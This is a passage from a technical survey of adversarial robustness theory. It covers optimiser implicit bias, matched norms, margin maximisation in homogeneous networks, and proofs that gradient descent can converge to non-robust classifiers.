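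The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The attacker shifts each non-robust input just enough to make its mean zero. This does no immediate damage because the model ignores that input, but it means the model would gain nothing by using it. In the two-point example at $\varepsilon=\tfrac38$, the attacker can keep the model at $(1,0)$ by lowering the second input by any amount between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac38$. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust inputs. Minimising the closed-form worst-case loss directly also gives these inputs zero weight.

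They also compared the two procedures on 10,000 synthetic training examples. The classifier trained with the alternating procedure classified all clean inputs correctly but had zero accuracy under attack. Its weights kept fluctuating, while those trained with the closed-form loss were more stable.

Keeping the attacked points from all earlier rounds would stop the cycle in the two-point example, because $(1,0)$ is the maximum-margin classifier for the accumulated points. But Charles and colleagues proved that if training may return any classifier that fits the accumulated points, reaching a given ℓ2-margin can take a number of rounds exponential in the dimension, even with only two original training points. Suppose every classifier so far has a margin of half the attack radius. The old attacked points then rule out a new classifier with that margin only if it lies within 60 degrees of an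 earlier one, and a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are all more than 60 degrees apart.

Taking one optimiser step per attack, as is usual, avoids the cycle if the steps are small, because it descends the worst-case loss directly. With large steps, the weights of inputs weaker than $\varepsilon$ can still jump back and forth across zero. Feng and Paudice constructed data on which these jumps make the loss rise infinitely often, although by their convergence theorem the direction of the weights still converges.

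## Does matching the optimiser to the attack save data in linear models?

When data are scarce, a matched optimiser can make a linear classifier much more accurate under attack than gradient descent does. However, we can't tell from the simulations that show this how many examples it saves. Adding a penalty on the weights or rewriting the model can also give gradient descent the same advantage.

Tsilivis and colleagues simulated ℓ∞ attacks on 512-dimensional synthetic data. A fixed linear classifier $w^*$, called the teacher, labelled each input $x$ with the sign of $\langle w^*,x\rangle$. The teacher and the inputs could each be dense, with independent standard normal entries, or sparse, with a few entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. The sparsest vectors had four nonzero entries on average. Training sets ranged from 64 to 1,024 examples, and the test set had 262,144.

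They compared three learners: coordinate descent, gradient descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, in which each weight is a difference of two squares. All three minimised the exponential loss and stopped when the loss reached 0.001 or after 200,000 steps. The comparison therefore holds training loss equal, not computing time.

The team set the attack radius separately for each training set. They first ran coordinate descent for 100,000 steps without an attack and used the resulting ℓ∞-margin to estimate $\varepsilon^*$, the largest radius at which the set remains separable. They then trained at a fraction of $\varepsilon^*$ and tested at the same radius. This ensured that some linear classifier could fit every attacked training example, and the learners did reach 100% training accuracy, except on the largest sets of sparse inputs, where the margins were small and convergence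 was slow. With perfect training accuracy, the robust generalisation gap equals the error rate under attack on new data, so a 20-point difference in the gap is a 20-point difference in test accuracy.

### Where coordinate descent helped

With a dense teacher and dense inputs, the three learners generalised about equally well without an attack. Under attack at half of $\varepsilon^*$, coordinate descent and the diagonal network did much better than gradient descent, with a gap of more than 20 points when there were few training examples.

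With a 4-sparse teacher and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were ahead without an attack, because they favour sparse classifiers. Their lead grew when the team trained and tested with an attack of $\varepsilon^*/4$.

Coordinate descent did not help when the teacher was dense and the inputs were very sparse. Without an attack, gradient descent generalises much better on such data, and this advantage can outweigh what it loses under attack. The upper bounds on the error predicted this result.

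Tsilivis and colleagues also averaged the difference between coordinate descent and gradient descent over training-set sizes from 64 to 1,024, for many combinations of sparsity and radius. Every size counts equally in this average, so sizes up to 128, where the largest differences occurred, get only 7% of the weight.

The optimiser that was more accurate under attack was sometimes less accurate on clean inputs. On dense data at half of $\varepsilon^*$, coordinate descent generalised better than gradient descent on attacked inputs but worse on clean ones.

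### Why the bounds missed the largest effect

The upper bounds predicted that ℓ1 and ℓ2 control would perform about equally under attack when both the teacher and the inputs are dense, so they do not explain the largest effect in the simulations. The bounds assume that the teacher withstands the attack on every possible input. Normally distributed inputs violate this assumption because some lie very close to the teacher's decision boundary.

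The assumption fails badly in this experiment. For a training set of 64 dense examples, the theorem about Gaussian matrices that Vilucchio and colleagues used gives a rough value of 0.25 for $\varepsilon^*$, so an attack at half of $\varepsilon^*$ changes each input by up to 0.12. A dense teacher has $\|w^*\|_1/\|w^*\|_2\approx 18$, and this attack shifts its score by about 2.2 standard deviations. Only 3% of new points lie that far from the teacher's boundary, so the teacher would be wrong on 97% of attacked points.

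A classifier with more concentrated weights can thus do better under attack than the rule that produced the labels. At this radius, the same approximation gives a ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ of about 11 for gradient descent and about 6 for coordinate descent. Coordinate descent's weights point further from the teacher's, so it is less accurate on clean inputs, but the attacker can shift its scores by only about half as much.

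The predicted accuracies for 64 dense examples, assuming that both optimisers have fully converged, are as follows.

| Radius | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 55% |
| $\varepsilon^*/4$ | 25% | 41% |
| $\varepsilon^*/2$ | 12% | 28% |
| $3\varepsilon^*/4$ | 9% | 17% |
| $\varepsilon^*$ | 10% | 10% |

The predicted difference at half of $\varepsilon^*$ is 16 points, somewhat less than in the simulations. One possible reason is that the simulated runs stopped at a training loss of 0.001, before gradient descent had reached its limit.

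Under every attack in the table, both classifiers are right less than half the time, so they do worse than a classifier that gives every input the same answer. The gap of more than 20 points between them is good evidence that the optimiser affects robustness, but neither classifier would be useful under these attacks. The result for sparse teachers is more relevant in practice, because a sparse teacher can itself withstand much stronger attacks.

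### Larger radii: two findings that seem to conflict

Vilucchio and colleagues found that the choice of norm matters more as the attack grows stronger. Yet all optimisers approach the same solution as the radius approaches $\varepsilon^*$. Both effects appear in the table, where the difference between the two optimisers rises from $-4$ points without an attack to about 16 points at moderate radii, and then falls to zero.

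A larger radius makes a large ℓ1 norm more harmful, but it also pushes gradient descent towards a smaller one. In the approximation above, the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ for gradient descent falls from 18 without an attack to 14, 11, 8 and then 6 at $\varepsilon^*$, while for coordinate descent it stays at 6. At small radii the first effect is stronger, so coordinate descent's advantage grows with the radius. Near $\varepsilon^*$ the norms hardly differ, so little advantage remains. Tsilivis and colleagues likewise found that the average advantage of coordinate descent grew between zero and $\varepsilon^*/4$, and that the two methods performed alike beyond some larger radius.

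The two findings also concern different methods. Vilucchio and colleagues compared explicit penalties of tuned strength, which influence the solution even beyond $\varepsilon^*$, where no classifier can fit all the attacked examples. The choice of penalty can therefore still matter there, although every optimiser reaches the same solution.

### How many more examples does gradient descent need?

In the experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, the attack radius depended on the training set's margin. Adding examples can lower this margin but cannot raise it, so larger training sets came with weaker attacks. Because the radius changes along each curve, the curves do not show how sample-efficient the learners are.

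This effect is large. A classifier's smallest score on the training set is at most its average score, so $\varepsilon^*$ cannot exceed the largest entry of the vector $\frac1m\sum_i y_ix_i$. With dense data in 512 dimensions, that entry is about 0.42 for 64 examples and 0.15 for 1,024. A learner's accuracy along the curve therefore improves partly because it has more data and partly because the attack is weaker. If gradient descent with 256 examples matched the accuracy of coordinate descent with 64, that would not show that it needs four times as many examples, because it would have faced a weaker attack.

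At the radii that produced the largest differences, a sample ratio may not exist. If the radius stays at 0.12, half of $\varepsilon^*$ for 64 dense examples, and the training set doubles, the Gaussian approximation predicts that gradient descent improves from 12% to 17%, while coordinate descent falls from 28% to 22%. Coordinate descent gets worse because fitting more attacked examples requires more nonzero weights, which makes the classifier more vulnerable. With even more examples, the training set soon stops being separable at this radius, and both optimisers reach the same solution. Gradient descent would then never match coordinate descent's original 28% while still fitting its training set.

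A useful test would fix an attack radius at which the teacher's predictions stay the same on most inputs, then train models with each optimiser on increasingly large datasets until they reached, say, 80% accuracy under attack. For a sparse teacher, the upper bounds suggest that this test could show a large saving in data, but they do not prove that gradient descent needs the extra examples.

### A penalty instead of an optimiser

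In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Robust ML*, a talk on the same work, Frank, Srebro and colleagues argued that the optimisation process, rather than the learner, determines the regularisation. For a linear model, however, the learner can choose the regularisation by adding an ℓ1 penalty to the loss.

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that the two approaches are closely related. They considered training without adversarial examples on separable data with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution's direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, measured in the dual of the penalty's norm. A vanishing ℓ1 penalty therefore leads to the largest ℓ∞-margin, as coordinate descent does. If the penalised problem has a unique solution, any optimiser that solves it gives the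 same classifier, so the optimiser's own bias has no effect.

An ℓ1 penalty adds little to the cost of gradient descent. After an ordinary step with learning rate $\eta$ that leads to weights $v$, the proximal gradient method, which Faghri and colleagues used, shrinks each weight towards zero:

$$w_j=\mathrm{sign}(v_j)\,\max\big(|v_j|-\eta\lambda,\,0\big).$$

With $\eta\lambda=0.1$, for example, the weights $(0.8,-0.3,0.05)$ become $(0.7,-0.2,0)$.

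A penalty of fixed strength also works when the attacked data are not separable. The learner can tune its strength, $\lambda$, for instance to allow a few training errors in return for smaller weights. Yin and colleagues found that such a penalty reduced the robust generalisation gap on MNIST. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) reports better accuracy with an ℓ1 penalty than without one in high-dimensional sparse linear models, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 result shows that an ℓ1 penalty can help simply because the true classifier is sparse, even when the penalty does not match the attack.

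Adversarial training may already have some of the penalty's effect. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that ℓ∞ adversarial training produces sparse solutions in linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Similarly, in classification, the ℓ∞ attack pushes gradient descent towards a small ℓ1 norm.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared three learners, none of which was gradient descent with an explicit ℓ1 penalty. Their simulations show that solutions with a small ℓ1 norm have an advantage, but not that getting this advantage requires a different optimiser.

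### How diagonal networks favour sparse weights

The diagonal linear network in the simulations is further evidence that the optimiser can stay the same. Gradient descent trained both this network and the ordinary linear model. The network's weights have the form $w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$, which turns gradient descent's bias towards a small ℓ2 norm of the parameters into a bias towards a small ℓ1 norm of the weights.

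The training process shows how this preference arises. Let $g_j$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $w_j$. By the chain rule, gradient descent with very small steps changes $a_j$ at the rate $-2a_jg_j$ and $b_j$ at the rate $2b_jg_j$. Each parameter changes in proportion to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If both start at $a_0$, and $S_j$ is the total of $-g_j$ over time, then

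$$w_j = a_0^2\big(e^{4S_j}-e^{-4S_j}\big).$$

In the ordinary model, starting from zero, the weight would simply be $S_j$.

Take a single training example with inputs $(1,\tfrac12)$ and label $+1$, and no attack. The slope for the second weight is always half the slope for the first, so $S_2=S_1/2$. Ordinary gradient descent keeps the weights in the ratio 2 to 1. In the diagonal network, the ratio depends on the starting point:

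| Starting value $a_0^2$ | Second weight when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.00003 |

From a large starting value, the network behaves like the ordinary model. From a tiny one, the first weight has to grow by a factor of about a billion, while the second grows only by the square root of that factor, so the stronger input dominates. Tsilivis and colleagues chose a starting value of about $10^{-9}$ to bring out the bias early. A smaller starting value strengthens the preference for sparse weights, but any weight then takes longer to become large.

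With many training examples, the slopes no longer keep a fixed ratio, and the analysis is harder. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that deep diagonal networks and general two-layer ones minimise a modified ℓ1 norm when they are initialised infinitely close to zero. For adversarial training, the proof guarantees only a stationary point, which may not have the smallest ℓ1 norm, so the theory does not guarantee the diagonal network's good results in the simulations.

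### Robustness from ordinary training

Faghri and colleagues also showed that ordinary training with a matched optimiser makes a linear model as robust as possible on its training set. One advantage over adversarial training is that nobody has to choose a radius. In their experiments, adversarial training found the most robust classifier only when given the largest separable radius, which in practice one would have to find by training several models.

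They tested this on data with 100 normally distributed inputs and between 3 and 100 training examples, labelled by a random linear classifier. For each attack, classifiers trained with the matched optimiser or the corresponding penalty withstood larger perturbations than those trained with the other methods. The differences grew as the number of examples fell. This makes sense because more classifiers fit a smaller set of examples, so the optimiser has more effect on which one training finds.

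These results concern perturbations of the training points. Faghri and colleagues made no claim about new data, saying that such a claim would require assumptions about the data distribution. Their experiments therefore support the theory of margins but do not measure sample efficiency. The simulations of Tsilivis and colleagues are needed to connect margins to sample efficiency. In those with a dense teacher and sparse inputs, the classifier with the largest ℓ∞-margin on the training set was the worse one on new data.

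Faghri and colleagues also showed that a change of architecture can protect against an attack it was not designed to resist. In a linear convolutional network, each layer slides a set of weights along its input, and the network still computes a linear score. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, turns convolution into multiplication. If $\hat w_k$ is the strength of the whole classifier at frequency $k$, a two-layer network has $\hat w_k=\hat u_k\hat v_k$, where $\hat u_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the strengths of its two layers at that frequency. For a given product, the smallest value of $|\hat u_k|^2+|\hat v_k|^2$ is $2|\hat w_k|$. A small ℓ2 norm of the parameters therefore means a small ℓ1 norm of the classifier's strengths across frequencies, for the same reason as in the diagonal network.

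Gradient descent on such a network therefore finds the classifier that is most robust on the training set when the attacker may change every frequency by at most $\varepsilon$. Faghri and colleagues called this a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack. With two inputs, the two frequencies are the sum and the difference of the inputs, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Consider again the single training point $(2,1)$ with label $+1$:

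| Model trained with gradient descent | Direction of w | Fourier-ℓ∞ distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear model | (2, 1) | 1.77 | **1.67** |
| Two-layer convolutional network | (1, 1) | **2.12** | 1.5 |

The convolutional network withstands a stronger Fourier attack but only a weaker ordinary ℓ∞ attack. The guarantee holds for almost all separable data sets, under conditions on the step size and convergence. With more than two layers, the theory again guarantees only a stationary point.

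The guarantee does not extend to non-linear networks. Faghri and colleagues ran Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks on leading robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, most of them trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, and found that the networks had almost no accuracy left at a radius of 20/255. Reducing the penalty made linear classifiers more robust on the training set, but with TRADES on CIFAR-10, weaker regularisation reduced robustness.

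### The cost of coordinate descent, and what one has to know beforehand

Each step of coordinate descent computes the slope for every weight to find the largest, so it takes about as much computation as a step of gradient descent but changes only one weight. Starting with all weights at zero, coordinate descent therefore needs at least 300 steps to reach a classifier with 300 nonzero weights. Faghri and colleagues found that coordinate descent approached the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm more slowly than gradient descent approached the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. After 10,000 steps on 100 weights, coordinate descent still fell slightly short of the exact solution from a convex solver, a program that solves the norm-minimisation problem directly.

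For small linear models, a linear programming solver is the better tool. The classifier with the largest ℓ∞-margin solves a linear programme and is the same for every training radius below $\varepsilon^*$, so the solver can find it without adversarial examples or a matched optimiser. For larger models, training with a penalty or a diagonal network takes about as much computation per step as gradient descent.

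All of these methods require choosing the attack before training, and a classifier built for ℓ∞ attacks can be the weakest one against ℓ1 attacks, as coordinate descent was on the point $(2,1)$. *The best algorithm for adversarial training*, a summary of the argument for matched optimisers, recommends steepest descent in the dual norm of the attack because it maximises the margin in the right geometry and optimises a more favourable bound. The claim about the margin holds for linear models in general, but the claim about the bound fails when the teacher is dense and the inputs are sparse.

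Practitioners can measure how sparse the inputs are before training, but not how sparse the teacher is. They could train with both norms and compare the results under attack on held-out examples. With 64 held-out examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 6 points, so this test could detect a difference of 20 points but would often miss one of 5. The held-out examples also count towards the data that the method needs. This matters most when data are scarce, which is also when the choice of norm makes the largest difference.

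## Does a larger margin in a deep network mean more robustness?

When an optimiser enlarges the margin of a linear model, it moves the decision boundary away from the training points. In a deep network, steepest descent in any norm also tends to enlarge a margin, but this margin measures the network's scores relative to the size of its parameters, not the distance from inputs to the decision boundary. A network with a larger margin can fail under much smaller attacks than one with a smaller margin.

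### Homogeneous networks

The theorems apply to networks whose output changes in a simple way when all the parameters grow together. Let the vector $\theta$ hold every parameter of a network $f$. The network is homogeneous of order $L$ if

$$f(x;c\theta)=c^L f(x;\theta)\quad\text{for every } c>0 .$$

A two-layer ReLU network is a simple non-linear example:

$$f(x;\theta)=\sum_j v_j\max\big(0,\ \langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j\big).$$

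Each term is a neuron, and the function $\max(0,z)$ is the ReLU. A neuron is active, meaning it contributes to the output, only if $\langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j$ is positive. Doubling all the $w_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$ multiplies the output by four, so the order is 2. The order of a deeper ReLU network equals its number of layers, provided it has no bias terms and no skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer.

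Multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction. To compare networks, one therefore divides the smallest score on the training set by the matching power of the parameter norm:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i y_i f(x_i;\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L} .$$

The name "parameter margin" keeps this quantity apart from the ℓp-margin, which is a distance.

### KKT points

Finding the largest parameter margin is equivalent to solving

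$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

For a linear model this problem is convex, so any point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are first-order conditions for an optimum, is a global optimum. For a network the problem is usually not convex, and a point that satisfies these conditions, called a KKT point, may be far from the best solution.

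With the ℓ2 norm, the conditions require that every score is at least 1 and that

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $\lambda_i$ can be positive only if example $i$ has a score of exactly 1. In a two-layer ReLU network, the condition on the weights of neuron $j$ becomes

$$w_j=v_j\sum_{i\,:\,\text{neuron } j \text{ active on } x_i}\lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i .$$

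So the weights of each neuron are a combination of the training examples on which it is active.

A network with two neurons and no biases can fit the examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label $+1$, by giving each its own neuron, with $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(0,1)$ and $v_1=v_2=1$. Both scores are then 1, and the KKT conditions hold with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, so this solution is a KKT point with $\|\theta\|_2^2=4$. A single neuron with $w=(0.84,0.84)$ and $v=1.19$ also gives both examples a score of 1, but its squared norm is only 2.83, the smallest possible.

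The solution with two neurons isn't even a local optimum. Changing the first neuron's weights to $(1,\delta)$ raises the score of the second example, so the second neuron can shrink, and the squared norm falls to $4-2\delta+\delta^2$. The solution still satisfies the KKT conditions because the second example gives the first neuron an input of exactly zero. The ReLU has a kink there, and the conditions allow its slope to be taken as zero.

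*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) studied whether the KKT points that training reaches in several architectures are global optima, local optima or neither. In some cases they are not even locally optimal, as Tsilivis and colleagues noted in *Flavors of Margin*.

### Why the parameter margin rises

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved the main result for gradient descent. They assumed that the loss has an exponential tail, such as the exponential or logistic loss, and that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the parameter margin never falls. The loss goes to zero, the parameters grow without bound, and any direction the parameters approach is the direction of a KKT point for the ℓ2 norm.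 The proof needs infinitely small steps (gradient flow) for ReLU networks, but it also covers small finite steps for smooth homogeneous networks.

In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis and colleagues extended both parts to steepest descent in any norm, again with infinitely small steps. Sign descent, for example, approaches KKT points of the problem with $\|\theta\|_\infty$ in place of $\|\theta\|_2$. The ICLR 2025 version proved convergence to ordinary KKT points only for norms whose square is a smooth function, which left out coordinate descent and sign descent. A later version removed this restriction by showing directly that the limit satisfies the KKT conditions. The new proof gives no bound on how close the network is to a KKT point after a finite time.

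The proof that the margin rises is short. Write $\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$ for the exponential loss, where $q_i=y_if(x_i;\theta)$ is the score of example $i$. The soft margin replaces the smallest score by $\log(1/\mathcal L)$:

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L} .$$

With $m$ examples, it differs from the parameter margin by at most $\log m/\|\theta\|^L$, which vanishes as the parameters grow. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives $\langle\theta,\nabla_\theta q_i\rangle=Lq_i$. Since no score is below $\log(1/\mathcal L)$,

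$$\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle=L\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\ \ge\ L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L).$$

The left side is at most $\|\theta\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*$, by the definition of the dual norm. If $\mathcal L<1$, which means that the network classifies every training example correctly, dividing gives

$$\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}\ \ge\ \frac{L}{\|\theta\|} .$$

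Steepest descent lowers the loss by $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*$ per unit of distance travelled, so the left side is the rate at which $\log\log(1/\mathcal L)$ rises. The right side is the fastest rate at which $L\log\|\theta\|$ can rise per unit of distance. The logarithm of the soft margin is $\log\log(1/\mathcal L) - L\log\|\theta\|$, so it can't fall.

The argument works only for the norm that defines the optimiser's steps, so gradient descent may lower the parameter margin in the ℓ1 norm while raising it in the ℓ2 norm. It is also weaker than the proof for linear models, which compared the gradient with the best possible classifier $u$ to show that the margin reaches its maximum. In a network, moving the parameters towards a better solution may first make the scores worse, so the argument can compare the gradient only with the current parameters $\theta$.

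Many modern networks are not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the KKT result for gradient descent to nearly homogeneous networks, including some with skip connections.

### When the larger margin belongs to the weaker network

In a linear model, the weight vector $w$ contains all the parameters and is also the slope of the score with respect to the input. Dividing the score by a norm of $w$ therefore gives the exact distance to the decision boundary in the dual norm. In a network, the slope depends on products of parameters and on which neurons are active at the input. The parameters and the slope differ even in a diagonal linear network, where a small ℓ2 norm of the parameters means a small ℓ1 norm of the weight vector they produce.

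The parameter margin still gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In a two-layer ReLU network, the ℓ2 norm of the slope is at most $\sum_j|v_j|\|w_j\|_2$, which is at most $\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2$. Every training point is therefore at an ℓ2 distance of at least $2\gamma(\theta)$ from the boundary. But the bound adds up the slopes of all the neurons, even if they are never active together, so a network with a small parameter margin can be much more robust than the bound guarantees.

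An example with 100 inputs and 100 training points shows how misleading the margin can be. Each point has a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The first 50 points have label $+1$ and the other 50 have label $-1$. Three networks give every point a score of exactly 1:

- The averaging network has one neuron per class. The first adds up the first 50 coordinates and raises the output, and the second adds up the other 50 and lowers it.
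- The specialised network has one neuron per training point. Neuron $k$ computes $\max(0,x_k)$.
- The thresholded network also has one neuron per point, but with a bias of $-1$, so that neuron $k$ computes $\max(0,2x_k-1)$.

The table gives the squared parameter norms and the distance from a training point to the decision boundary. Each norm is the smallest that scaling the two layers can give.

| Network | Squared ℓ2 norm | Squared ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
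|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | **28** | **800** | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Specialised | 200 | 40,000 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Thresholded | 447 | 120,000 | **0.50** | **0.50** |

Since every score is 1, the parameter margin is one divided by the squared norm. The averaging network has 16 times the ℓ2 parameter margin of the thresholded network but withstands an ℓ2 perturbation only a fifth as large. An attacker can defeat the averaging network by lowering each of the first 50 coordinates of a positive point by slightly more than 0.01 and raising the others by the same amount. Each change has little effect alone, but every neuron adds up 50 of them. In the thresholded network, the same changes leave 99 of the 100 neurons inactive. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings this network's score to zero lowers the point's own coordinate by 0.5.

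The averaging network has the largest ℓ2 parameter margin of all two-layer ReLU networks without biases on these data, so its weakness doesn't come from the gap between KKT points and true optima. It is also no more robust than the best linear classifier, since both withstand an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.10.

The averaging network also has the larger margin in the norms of coordinate descent and sign descent. In coordinate descent's ℓ1 norm, its margin is 150 times that of the thresholded network. In sign descent's norm, it is 100 times as large if both networks have the same number of neurons and use them all. These comparisons don't determine which solution either optimiser would reach. But they show that a preference for small ℓ1 norms need not protect a network against ℓ∞ attacks, even though coordinate descent is the matched optimiser for those attacks on a linear model.

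In practice, robustness can still improve as the parameter margin rises. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for longer than usual and found that the networks withstood noticeably larger ℓ2 perturbations, on both training and test images. Their experiment follows a network along a single training run and doesn't compare it with more robust networks that training never reaches.

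### Robust networks that gradient descent doesn't find

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this problem occurs for a whole class of data sets. They considered two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained without adversarial examples, and inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. Each class must contain at least a fixed share of the $m$ examples, and the examples must be nearly orthogonal. If $s$ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, the condition is

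$$m\ \le\ \frac{d+1}{3(s+1)} .$$

By the theorem, every KKT point for the ℓ2 norm has a single vector $z$, of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$, that changes the predicted label of every training example. The attacker subtracts $z$ from the positive examples and adds it to the negative ones. But if no inner product between two different examples exceeds $cd$ in absolute value, for some constant $c<1$, there is a network with one neuron per example that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to $\tfrac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$. For orthogonal examples, this is the thresholded network above, apart from the scale of the inputs.

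The size of the difference depends on the data. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$ and the inner products stay bounded, a perturbation of constant length is enough to make the trained network misclassify, while the robust network withstands a length proportional to $\sqrt d$. For random points on the sphere, the theorem allows about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and the perturbation needed to change the trained network's output has length about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, that length is 10, compared with the 100 that the robust network withstands.

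The KKT conditions explain why the attack works. The vector $z$ is a multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$. By the formula above, each neuron's weight vector $w_j$ is $v_j$ times a non-negative combination of the vectors $y_ix_i$. When the examples are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of $w_j$ with $\sum_i y_ix_i$ therefore has the same sign as $v_j$. Subtracting $z$ lowers the input to every neuron with positive $v_j$ and raises the input to every neuron with negative $v_j$, and both changes push the output down, as the attacker wants.

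The conditions also exclude the thresholded network. A bias behaves like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so for a neuron that is active on only one example, the weights and the bias must equal their inputs times the same factor. If neuron $k$ has a weight of 2 on its own input, its bias has to be 2, but the thresholded network needs a bias of $-1$ to keep the neuron inactive under small perturbations of other examples.

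The theorem holds for any width and any starting point, as long as the training loss goes to zero. Vardi and colleagues also proved a version for larger data sets, which limits only how many examples have exactly the smallest score. It is hard to know in advance whether a data set meets this condition. In their experiments, the same vector $z$ changed the labels of almost all the examples even when there were far more examples than input dimensions.

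### More data does not remove this bias

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers attacks on training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for new inputs. Its data come from $k$ clusters with centres of length $\sqrt d$, normally distributed noise and one label per cluster. Once the training set has about $k$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, every KKT point classifies clean test inputs well. But a perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ can change the network's answer on a test input, even though a two-layer ReLU network exists that withstands perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$. Min and Vidal pointed out that the harmful perturbation is shorter than the centres by a factor of about $\sqrt k$.

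This failure differs from the one in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where no learner could be robust without more examples. In the cluster model, ordinary training with gradient flow leads to a network that is not robust even when the training set is arbitrarily large. This happens although gradient descent is the matched optimiser for ℓ2 attacks on a linear model, where ordinary training gives the most robust classifier on the training set.

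The conditions on the data are demanding. If $s$ is now the largest absolute inner product between two centres and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, the theorem requires

$$k\,\big(s+4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d+1\big)\ \le\ \frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d+1}{10} .$$

If the centres are orthogonal and there is very little noise ($\sigma=1/\sqrt d$), the theorem's conditions allow at most nine clusters in 3,072 input dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With $\sigma=1$, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions. The theorem proves that the implicit bias can cause a lack of robustness, but it doesn't establish how much of the weakness of real image classifiers comes from that bias.

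### Changing the activation instead of the optimiser

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept gradient flow and changed the neurons. In nearly the same cluster model, with $K$ orthogonal centres scaled to length 1, they replaced each ReLU neuron by

$$v_j\,\frac{\max(0,\langle w_j,x\rangle)^p}{\|w_j\|_2^{\,p-1}} .$$

For $p=1$ this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For larger $p$, an input of length 1 produces the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $x$ and $w_j$, so a neuron responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. The network remains homogeneous of order 2.

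In the 100-point example, changing the exponent $p$ changes which solution has the larger margin. The table gives the squared ℓ2 norm that each network needs to score 1 on every point.

| Exponent $p$ | Averaging network | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **28** | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,414 | **200** |

The angle between a training point and the averaging neuron of its class is about 82 degrees (cosine 0.14). Each increase of $p$ by one therefore shrinks that neuron's response to the point by a factor of about seven, and the averaging network needs larger weights to compensate. The specialised neurons point directly at their examples, so they need the same weights at every $p$. For $p=3$, the specialised network, which has no biases, has the larger margin and withstands ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.71.

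Min and Vidal proved that both classifiers are accurate on clean data when the dimension is high enough compared with the noise and the number of clusters. They also proved that the averaging classifier fails under ℓ2 attacks slightly larger than $1/\sqrt K$, while the specialised one withstands attacks up to nearly $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$ when $p\ge2$.

The classifiers in these proofs were constructed by hand, and it was only a conjecture that training would reach them. Under this conjecture, gradient flow from small random starting weights should approach the averaging classifier for $p=1$ and the specialised one for $p$ from 3 up to some limit. If $p$ is too large, the neurons respond to almost nothing and training stalls. Experiments on synthetic data supported the conjecture, and on real data sets, two-layer networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks.

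Later work has proved much of it. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network approaches the averaging classifier if the second layer is held fixed and the training settings meet certain conditions. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) studies the changed activation. For normally distributed clusters with orthogonal centres of equal length, it determines the largest ℓ2 attack that any accurate classifier can withstand, and proves that gradient flow finds a classifier that withstands attacks of that size without training on adversarial examples.

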